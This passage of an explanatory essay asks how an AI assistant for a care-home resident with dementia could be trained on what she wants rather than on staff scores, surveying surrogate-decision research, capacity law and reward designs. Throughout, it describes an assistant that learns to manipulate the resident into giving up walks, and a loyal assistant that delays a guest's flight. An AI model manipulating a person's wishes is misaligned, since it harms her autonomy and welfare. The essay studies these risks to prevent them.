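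Some limits apply to the business too. The same version ruled out using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found those red lines unchanged in 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most other rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change. Several weeks of remarks about slippery paths could well amount to manipulation, but a model that considers one conversation at a time might not recognise it.

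In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but it should not treat a prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has made. An assistant following this guidance couldn't justify cancelling Ruth's walk on the grounds that she would later be glad. OpenAI has also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them.

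People who are neither users nor deployers have less protection. One of the Spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But these people can't give the model instructions. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the top level, where nobody outside OpenAI can override it, to a level where users can. The change may make little practical difference, but bystanders can't object to it in the conversation.

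Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Businesses, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere, and should not manipulate them against their own interests. Under these rules, a care home could switch off phone calls, but the assistant would have to tell Ruth that it couldn't ring her daughter, rather than just suggest music until she forgot.

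Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions from anyone other than Anthropic, operators and users as information, while still showing those people care and consideration. Claude should also not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. The woman who wants her father to accept a carer could get advice on how to raise the subject, but not a plan for tricking him. Claude would still learn of her father's wishes mainly from her.

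Making an AI more loyal to its user wouldn't solve that problem. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that an assistant should put its user's interests ahead of those of the companies that make or fund it. This would help Ruth, the user, against the care home, but it could leave the father worse off. The paper discusses an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who imagines a man who has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general, and whose loyal assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

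One proposal is that a sophisticated assistant would learn from its user how much weight to give other people, within some hard ethical limits, while simpler assistants could have a required minimum. If the user is a woman whose assistant's actions affect her father, his protection above that minimum would depend on how much she cares about what he wants.

Both companies' rules mainly cover how a model should respond to instructions, but a deployer also influences the model by choosing what to reward. A care home could write faultless instructions for Ruth's assistant and then keep whichever version its staff scored highest.

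## Finding out what the affected person wants

Before a developer could train Ruth's assistant on what she wants, somebody would have to find out what that is. The most direct way is to ask her. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can reliably rate their own quality of life. Other methods become more useful as memory and language decline, but they rely more on somebody else's judgement.

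### Asking in a form the person can use

An ordinary satisfaction question is hard for someone with dementia. To say how the assistant did this week, Ruth would have to remember the week, weigh the good against the bad and turn the result into a number. An adapted interview asks about one thing at a time, soon after it happens, and offers a few clear answers. It can also let her answer by pointing. With Talking Mats, a communication aid from the University of Stirling, an interviewer hands over a picture card for a topic such as going outdoors, and the person places it under a symbol for liking it, disliking it or being unsure. In a 2007 study by Joan Murphy and colleagues, 31 people with dementia communicated more effectively with the mats than in ordinary or structured conversation.

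Nobody can measure the accuracy of these methods in the usual way, because there is no better record of Ruth's wishes to compare her answers with. An interviewer can ask her again on another day, but a different answer might mean that she has changed her mind. The cards also limit what she can say. Ruth can't complain that the assistant keeps changing the subject if nobody has made a card for that.

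She may also say yes to whatever the interviewer asks. In 1981 Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad, and many said yes to both. Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki argued in 1996 that interviewers cause some of this by repeating or rewording a question until they get an answer they can write down.

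Ruth has a further reason to please the person asking whether she likes the assistant, because that person may also decide how soon someone answers her bell. A complaint might lose her some goodwill or hurt the feelings of a care worker she is fond of, while praise carries no such risk. This error doesn't average out, because it always favours whatever Ruth thinks the staff want to hear. If she thinks they would like her to stay indoors, she may tell them she likes it there.

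An interviewer from outside the home could help, provided that staff never see individual answers and Ruth believes this. Asking her one day whether she would like to go out, and another day whether she would rather stay in, would at least show whether she says yes out of habit. Even published self-reports may include some of the carer's opinions. Engel and colleagues warn that carers may have helped some people with dementia fill in their questionnaires, which would bias any comparison between self-reports and carers' reports.

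### Assent and refusal in behaviour

*Assent* is a person's agreement to something, in words or behaviour, whether or not it legally counts as consent. Ruth might assent to putting on her coat by holding out her arms, or refuse by turning away. Schuck, Dwyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children* that people can also show consent by carrying on with an activity unprompted.

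Researchers can make this more systematic by offering choices. In 1997 Gregory Hanley and colleagues taught two children with destructive behaviour that pressing different switches led to short sessions of different treatments, and then let them choose. Both preferred a treatment in which they could ask for an adult's attention and get it. The children only had to understand what followed each switch, not a questionnaire. A care home could offer Ruth her coat and a photograph of the lounge every afternoon and record which she reaches for.

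The method can only rank the options somebody thought to offer, and a person may go along with something without wanting it. One autistic adult in Schuck and colleagues' study watched a video of a child in therapy and thought the child was "trying to acquiesce as much as possible" so that the adult in the video wouldn't become more forceful. Refusal is probably better evidence than acceptance, because a dependent person has less reason to fake it. But it can be hard to tell what Ruth is refusing. She may push the coat away because her shoulder hurts, and still want the walk.

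### Two questions for a carer

If Ruth can't answer and her behaviour is unclear, the home can ask someone who knows her, such as a care worker. The answer depends partly on the question. In a 2005 paper that Engel and colleagues build on, Pickard and Knight distinguished between asking the care worker how good she thinks Ruth's life is (the *proxy-proxy perspective*) and asking her how she thinks Ruth would answer (the *proxy-patient perspective*). Pickard and Knight called the difference between a self-report and a proxy's answer the *inter-rater gap*, and the difference between the proxy's two answers the *intra-proxy gap*.

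Most research, including the European study of 1,330 pairs described earlier, has asked carers for their own view. Engel and colleagues pooled 96 dementia studies to see whether carers come closer to the self-reports when asked to answer as the person would. The studies used different scales, so the researchers expressed each gap as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The gap was 0.53 when carers gave their own view (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.61) and 0.25 when they answered as the person would (0.12 to 0.38).

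The average gap appears to halve when carers guess the person's answer instead of giving their own view, but the two sets of studies also used different questionnaires. On one of them, DEMQOL, carers give only the answer they think the person would give, and they tended to guess too high. Pooling guesses that are too high with guesses that are too low brings the average gap closer to zero even if nobody guesses well. On the QoL-AD, a 13-item scale on which carers usually give lower scores than the person does, the average gap was 4.2 points when carers gave their own views and 4.3 when they guessed the person's answer, though only three studies had asked for guesses.

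Two studies used both questions, which makes for a fairer comparison.

| Questionnaire | Person's own score | Carer answering as the person would | Carer's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| QoL-AD (13 to 52) | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| EQ-5D-3L, a health index (1 is full health) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |
| Health rating from 0 to 100 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 |

The second question brought carers' answers closer to residents' every time, and it closed about half the gap on the first two measures. Agreement within individual pairs improved less. It was 0.26 for carers' own views and 0.36 for their guesses at residents' views, on a scale where anything under 0.5 counts as poor. A home that switched to the second question would get a better picture of its residents on average, but might still be badly wrong about an individual resident such as Ruth.

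Engel and colleagues mention one reason why carers find it hard to answer as the person with dementia would. People with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while family carers compare them with how they used to be. So Ruth's daughter has to stop comparing her mother with how she was ten years ago. Carers may also ignore the instruction and give their own opinion.

Some questionnaires ask raters for their own score and for the score they think the affected person would give. If a care worker gives staying indoors a 4 from her own point of view and a 1 from Ruth's, she already knows that Ruth would disagree. A single rating would hide that disagreement, which is useful to know about even if her guess at Ruth's score is a little off.

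### Deciding as the person would have decided

Doctors and relatives use a similar distinction when a patient can't make a decision. They can choose what the patient would have chosen, which is called *substituted judgement*, or what is best for the patient overall, which is called the *best interests* standard. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, instructions the patient left in advance usually take priority in many Western countries, followed by substituted judgement, and best interests is used only if people know little about what the patient would want.

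*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Researchers can test only indirectly how well relatives answer the factual question. They describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still decide, ask which treatments he would want, and separately ask his relative to predict his answers.

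*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patient would want 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a similar median of 71% in newer and older studies that included people with dementia or other cognitive impairment, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%.

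The review's evidence on preparing surrogates is a little more encouraging. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. In a study of only 14 pairs, all the surrogates who saw a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Some surrogates may know the patient well but have trouble picturing the situation.

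An accuracy of about 70% can mean very little if most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) includes a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always predicted the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18 for this choice and about zero for one of the other choices.

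People also overestimate how well they know each other. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over said about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. Between 35% and 81% of answers were correct, depending on the wish, yet more than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partners' wishes rather well or very well. Their confidence had some basis, since confident respondents did better. Respondents also got the general direction right for an average of 8.6 out of 11 general wishes, though they got the exact level of importance right for only 5.1.

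Surrogates may make some of their mistakes because they consider what would be good for the patient instead of what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

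Nearly all of this research concerns treatments that would save or prolong someone's life, and few relatives have seen the person make that kind of choice. Ruth's daughter has probably seen her mother go for thousands of walks, so she may well be a better judge of whether Ruth wants one. She may be a worse judge of how Ruth feels about an AI assistant, because Ruth had never used one before her illness.

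### What capacity law requires

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how others make decisions for adults who can't make their own. It applies to one decision at a time, so Ruth might be able to decide about a walk but not about selling her house. Before concluding that she can't decide, staff must take all practicable steps to help her, which can include simple language and visual aids. They can't conclude that she lacks capacity just because her decision seems unwise.

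If she still can't decide, section 4 requires a decision in her best interests, but much of the test concerns her own perspective. Whoever decides must encourage her to take part as far as possible. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her. Where practicable, they consult her carers both on what would be best for her and on what she would want, which are close to Pickard and Knight's two questions. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court said the purpose of the test is to consider matters "from the patient's point of view". Her wishes carry weight under the Act but don't automatically prevail.

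Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. States must also have safeguards to ensure that measures concerning legal capacity respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that when significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, states should replace best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". It also called for an end to systems in which one person decides for another based on an objective view of the other's interests. Canada and Australia had ratified the convention with statements that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

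A person's will and preferences can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler treats *will* as a person's deeper and more lasting commitments, and *preferences* as what she wants at the moment. Ruth may have valued being outdoors all her life but want to sit by the radiator this afternoon. In a care home, the care worker will often be the one who has to interpret what she wants.

### Predicting from a person's own words

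An algorithm might help with the interpretation. In 2014, the philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use a survey of many people's treatment choices to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed to answer the objection with a language model. Developers would fine-tune a general model, or train it further, on the patient's own text, which could include emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would then predict what the patient would choose, how strongly she would prefer it, and how much she would want her family involved.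 Ideally she would have agreed to this beforehand and said which material to leave out.

In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished or formally tested a prototype. The nearest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which applied conventional machine learning to survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. It did not use a language model tuned on anyone's writing. Its best results were 70.6% accurate, better than the predictions of people's partners. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would have been right 63% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because the samples differ.

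Language models have done better at predicting answers to general surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model then used each person's transcript to answer survey questions as that person. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency over two weeks. The model scored 0.83 on a survey of social attitudes, where 1 would mean that it matched people's answers as well as they repeated them. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interviews added just 0.09.

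A person's existing writing seems to be much less useful than an interview. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's social media posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did adding more of them. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes, for whom a personalised predictor should matter most. The study used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may get more out of the same posts.

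Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. A patient's family and doctors can read anything relevant she has written for themselves, and if she has written nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text in a style that sounds like her. Fine-tuning also loses the date of a remark, whom she made it to and whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the patient's writing and show relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. For Ruth, it might find an email to a friend about hating to be shut indoors. The search could still mislead by missing a passage in which she said the opposite, but her daughter could at least see what the suggestion was based on.

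Old passages may also be out of date. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Dementia also raises the question of whether earlier wishes should govern at all. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that they should, even if the person now seems content with something else, because they express her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the person's present interests and experiences. Ruth's recent words can mislead too. If the assistant has spent months warning her about slippery paths, a model tuned on her latest conversations will learn the fear those warnings caused.

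Even an accurate prediction isn't consent. When Ruth agrees to a walk, she can change her mind at the door, but a prediction that she would agree doesn't give her that control. She may also object to anyone predicting her wishes from her private messages, even if the prediction is right. Earp and colleagues accept that people can care how their wishes are predicted, which is why they want use of the predictor to be voluntary. They also intend it to support human surrogates, and surrogates seem to want that too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

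### Raters who were once in a similar position

A young child has no earlier decisions for a model to learn from, and may not be able to answer questions. But adults who were once in a similar position can say how an intervention looks to them. Schuck and colleagues showed 192 autistic adults five clips, each under a minute long, of a parent or clinician using pivotal response treatment with autistic boys aged two to four. In this play-based behavioural therapy, the child chooses the activity and gets what he wants when he tries to ask for it. The researchers didn't tell participants which therapy they were watching.

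Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that each intervention was acceptable, and the average was 4.1. They were less willing to suggest the interventions for other autistic children, averaging 3.7. Many liked the way adults followed the child's interests, but 40% of those who commented saw moments when an adult didn't. About 18% couldn't tell what the intervention was because it looked like ordinary play.

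One clip scored clearly lower than the others, at 3.1 for acceptability. A boy who did not yet speak wanted his mother to lift him up and said "ooh", but she held out for something closer to "up". This followed the therapy's guidelines for teaching first words, and the researchers had chosen the clip as an example of the method done correctly. Participants objected that the boy was already communicating. A rater who checked only whether the adult had followed the procedure would have missed that.

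The accuracy of these ratings is unknown because the study didn't obtain the boys' own views. Participants disagreed about what some of the children were feeling, and the short clips gave them little evidence. Parents and clinicians can fairly object, as they could to the survey of 235 autistic adults, that the participants may differ greatly from a child who doesn't speak. Only a quarter of the participants said they had received behavioural intervention as children, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of participants who hadn't. Nearly half of those who commented said that an activity one child enjoys could distress another.

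Their judgement is probably most useful for spotting things other raters overlook, such as a noise that might hurt or a demand that might teach a child to mask. There is no real equivalent group for Ruth, because people don't recover from the common forms of dementia and then describe them. People at an earlier stage could review her assistant's conversations, but they would be judging a condition they haven't reached. They could still notice if the assistant changed the subject whenever she asked for her daughter.

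## Using the person's standpoint in training and tests

If the care home has found out what Ruth wants, the simplest way to use her answers is to add them to the care worker's score. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains the assistant on

reward = (1 − w) × care worker's score + w × Ruth's score

In the earlier example, the care worker scored the walk, the distraction and the persuasion at 1, 2 and 4, while Ruth scored them at 4, 1 and −3. The combined score is now 1 + 3w for the walk and 4 − 7w for persuasion, so the walk scores higher than persuasion when w is above 0.3. It scores higher than distraction when w is above 0.25.

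That calculation uses the scores Ruth gives now. If she is asked after the persuasion, she scores staying in at +1, and the walk comes out ahead only if her scores get a weight above 0.5. If persuasion leaves her scoring staying in at s, that weight must be above 3/(7 − s). Once s reaches 4, she likes staying in as much as a walk, and no weight is enough.

The table shows how often the assistant chooses persuasion after training, with the same starting probabilities as before and β = 1.

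| Weight on Ruth's scores | Using her present scores | Using her scores after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 1% |

The assistant chose persuasion 10% of the time before training. With Ruth's later scores, even equal weighting makes persuasion slightly more common than that.

The right weight also depends on how each person uses the scale. If the care worker spread her scores twice as widely, at 2, 4 and 8, the weight would have to be 0.46 instead of 0.3 for the walk to beat persuasion. A developer can rescale both sets of scores to the same range, but that assumes the difference between the best and worst options matters equally to both people. Going outdoors may matter much more to Ruth than a quiet afternoon matters to the care worker.

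### A veto

The developer could instead forbid anything Ruth now scores below zero and train on the care worker's scores for the rest. This rules out persuasion, so the assistant suggests a walk with probability 0.42 and distraction with probability 0.58, just like the assistant that couldn't change Ruth. Her mean score is 2.3.

Ruth's mean score would be 3.0 if the developer removed persuasion and did no training, because the original assistant was twice as likely to choose a walk as distraction. The veto uses only the sign of Ruth's score, so her 4 for the walk and her 1 for distraction both pass, and the care worker's preference for distraction then decides. Stronger training makes this worse, and with β = 0.5 the assistant distracts her 79% of the time. With β back at 1, keeping the veto and also giving Ruth's scores a weight of 0.5 would raise the chance of a walk to 84%.

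A veto is also sensitive to errors near the line. If Ruth's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3, a veto based on a single interview would miss her objection to persuasion about 16% of the time and wrongly forbid the walk about 9% of the time. Averaging four interviews would reduce the chance of missing her objection to about 2%. The veto also has to apply to the persuasion as a whole, since Ruth might not mind any single remark.

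### Penalties for changing what someone wants

Developers can also penalise the change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add two terms to the usual objective of a system that chooses what to show people:

r(preferences now) + ν₁ × r(preferences at the start) + ν₂ × r(natural preferences)

Each r is the value of the item the person picked, judged by a different set of preferences. The natural preferences are those the person would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the extra terms.

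The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences they could read directly, giving all three terms equal weight.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Ordinary training | Training with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher sum is unsurprising, since the second system was trained to maximise it. The more useful result is that this system got about 30% less engagement than an ordinary recommender would have. The researchers also built the simulation so that a system would benefit from shifting preferences, and real settings may differ.

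Real developers can't observe preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the ordinary one. For a version of that recommender trained entirely on simulated behaviour, it estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer relying on that estimate would have known which system was worse, but not by how much.

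For Ruth, the care worker's score could replace the first term. If Ruth would still have wanted walks without the assistant, and both extra terms have a weight of 1, the walk scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, distraction scores 4 and persuasion scores −2. The ranking now matches the one Ruth would give. But somebody has to estimate how her wishes would have developed without the assistant, and dementia makes that very hard. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. If the assistant got her to try a choir she had never fancied, her earlier preferences would lower the assistant's score. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some recommenders that are safe.

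### Ignoring gains that come through her wishes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive to change a person's wishes by calculating the reward as if the wishes hadn't changed. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, as a person's political beliefs may be. If Z is the delicate part, a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action, the objective is

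U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā)

In Ruth's case, Z is her wish to go outdoors, and the default might be an assistant that never brings up falls. The care worker gave persuasion 4 points, all of which depend on changing that wish, so persuasion scores 0 when the wish is held fixed. Distraction keeps its 2 points because it works without changing what Ruth wants. After training with β = 1, the assistant chooses a walk 41% of the time, distraction 56% and persuasion 3%. As with the veto, the care worker's taste still largely determines the outcome.

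Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in, but it has no incentive to help them out either. Similarly, an assistant built this way might never try to weaken Ruth's wish, but if the wish faded for other reasons, the assistant could still benefit from the quieter afternoons.

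In a second experiment, a simulated recommender trained this way caused less drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences. The method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. If Ruth forgets a wish unless somebody mentions it, that wish may well fail this condition. When the system acts over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the effects on which the objective depends, so developers must rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

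### Agents that count their effect on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a reward for the situation it leaves behind. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agent that finishes its task in situation s earns

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × average of V(s)

V is a *value function*, which gives the total future reward that somebody else can expect from that situation. The average covers the value functions other people might have. The "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's count.

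With α₁ = 1 and Ruth as the other person, the reward is 1 + 4α₂ for the walk and 4 − 3α₂ for persuasion, so the walk has the higher reward when α₂ exceeds 3/7. This is the weighted reward in another form, since weights of 0.3 on Ruth and 0.7 on the care worker have the same ratio.

A small amount of consideration for another agent greatly improved that agent's score in the paper's grid-world experiment, where two agents each needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent cared only about itself, it kept the key and scored −24, which left the second agent with −123. With a caring coefficient just above 0.011, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33.

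A more cautious version penalises the agent for leaving people worse off than they started but gives no credit for making them better off. If Ruth starts at zero, the walk earns 1, distraction 2 and persuasion 4 − 3α₂. Distraction scores highest once α₂ exceeds 2/3, and the walk never does. Avoiding harm to Ruth is again a much weaker aim than doing what she wants.

Caring a great deal about one person can burden another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had a coefficient of 10 for somebody who hated people crossing their garden. It built a fence, and a third agent had to take a longer route. Weighting Ruth very heavily could likewise take staff away from residents who have no assistant. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer no method for finding out other people's value functions or putting them on a common scale.

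### Protecting what a person can do

An assistant might avoid the whole problem of finding out Ruth's wishes by protecting her ability to act on them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase a person's control over their surroundings, so that the assistant needn't guess the person's goal. The measure is *empowerment*. In the version common in this work, it is the mutual information between what the person does and what happens later:

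E = I(the person's next actions; the later state of the world)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the person's actions reveals about the outcome. If Ruth accepts a walk on half the days, declines on the rest, and always gets her way, E is 1 bit. If the assistant puts on music no matter what she says, E is 0. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed a more scalable form of this objective and showed that it could help stand-ins for people in the cooking game Overcooked.

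If Ruth asks for a walk on 80% of days and always gets one when she asks, E is about 0.72 bits. If persuasion cuts her requests to 5% of days, E falls to about 0.29, so the measure detects the loss. But E would fall in the same way if she had come to prefer cards. Taken literally, the formula also lets the assistant raise E by making her undecided, because E is highest when she is equally likely to choose either option.

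It also matters whose empowerment the developer chooses to increase. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. They measured the bystander's loss as

D = bystander's total empowerment with a reference assistant − the same total with the trained assistant

Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, across eight combinations of training objective and assistant capability. The worst result came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which kept the bystander out of the user's way. An assistant with the same powers but trained to increase the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 27% of layouts. If a care home treats the care worker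 as the user, Ruth is in the bystander's position, even in her own room.

Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward under this objective. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

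Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way of adding people up that favours whoever has least power. For each goal g a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would attain it, reduced for delay. The power of one person, and then of everyone together, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The first sum runs over possible goals and the second over people. A ζ above 1 favours goals a person can reach reliably, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. Ruth's power is 1 bit if she can choose for certain between going out and staying in, and 0 if she has no choice. With ξ = 1, no increase in a single care worker's power can compensate for Ruth losing that bit. Protecting it against the gains of 30 care workers, each starting with 1 bit, would require a ξ of about 5.

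This should protect Ruth against a locked door, but it may do little against persuasion. C(g) measures what she could attain *if* she wanted it, and if she were persuaded not to want a walk, she could still have one by asking. Heitzig and Potham also expect their agent might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour, if that helped those people reach their goals. Their paper contains proofs and small worked cases, but no trained system yet.

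### Asking after the consequences are known

A rater who scores a reply straight away has to guess how things will turn out, and the AI can influence the guess. Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues addressed this in *RLHS* (2025), which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The difference between the two kinds of score is roughly

immediate score = average value of the outcomes the rater expects

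hindsight score = value of the outcome the rater has seen

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the method simulates a plausible outcome and shows it to the rater before asking for a score. The researchers tested it on AI advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate feedback could raise users' satisfaction while serving them worse, and training on this hindsight feedback substantially reduced the problem.

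If the care worker saw that Ruth hadn't been out for a month and now struggled on the stairs, she might change her welfare score for persuasion from 1 to −1, which would lower its total from 4 to 2. Persuasion would then occur 16% of the time after training instead of 59%. It would still outscore the walk, because hindsight corrects the care worker's mistake about Ruth's welfare without changing how much the care worker values convenience or caution.

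Asking Ruth herself in hindsight could make matters worse, because the assistant has changed the standard she judges by, even if she is also better informed. A customer who bought the wrong television, by contrast, still wants what she wanted in the shop, so her later opinion is better informed. Showing Ruth a simulated outcome *before* the persuasion starts would let her judge it by her original standard, provided the simulation was honest and she could follow it.

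### Reward models for one person

Ruth can score a few options, but an assistant chooses among an enormous number of possible replies, so a reward model would have to predict the rest of her scores. The simplest approach is to fit a separate model for each person in the usual way, using only that person's comparisons.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that training a separate model for each person worked well. A method that also learned from other people improved on the separate models by up to 6%. Separate models mattered most for people with unusual tastes. For example, a pooled model worked badly for a simulated user who agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons, but a separate model did not have this problem.

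However, fitting models to individuals lowered their performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Two of the datasets were synthetic, with users who never contradicted themselves, so real people may be harder to model than the results suggest.

Most of these methods need far more comparisons than Ruth could give. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce the burden by learning a set of shared features from many raters, such as warmth or brevity, and then learning only how much a new person cares about each:

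score for person h = Σ (weight of feature k for h) × (amount of feature k in the reply)

They prove that collecting more ratings from the same few people leaves an error that only additional raters can remove. For a fixed number of ratings, their bound is lowest when each rating comes from a new person. This might suit a care home, where many residents could manage one comparison each. But if all the raters were care workers, the model might never learn a feature that residents care about and staff don't notice.

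Recent tests suggest that reward models are still poor at judging what suits a particular person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs of good replies, only one of which met the user's personal requirements. Guessing would pick the right reply half the time. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best subject area, while models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between about 49% and 68%. The comparison put the personalised models at a disadvantage, because some of them normally learn from several queries per user and the dataset had only one.

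Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real people's conversations and trained reward models to predict how people rated personalised replies. The predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). These reward models were small, but the strongest general-purpose AI judge did little better, at about 0.37.

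Three hired annotators gave those ratings, not the users whose details the replies drew on. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so the models may have been close to the best performance possible with such data. The result shows that third parties' opinions about what would suit someone are hard to predict, but it does not measure how well a model could predict that person's own opinion.

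In the same study, when annotators were unsure about a trait that a model had inferred from a conversation, the most common reason was that the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring that someone was learning French because they once asked for a translation. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with Ruth, inferring that she prefers to stay indoors because she once turned down a walk in the rain.

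### A test with people whose wishes are on record

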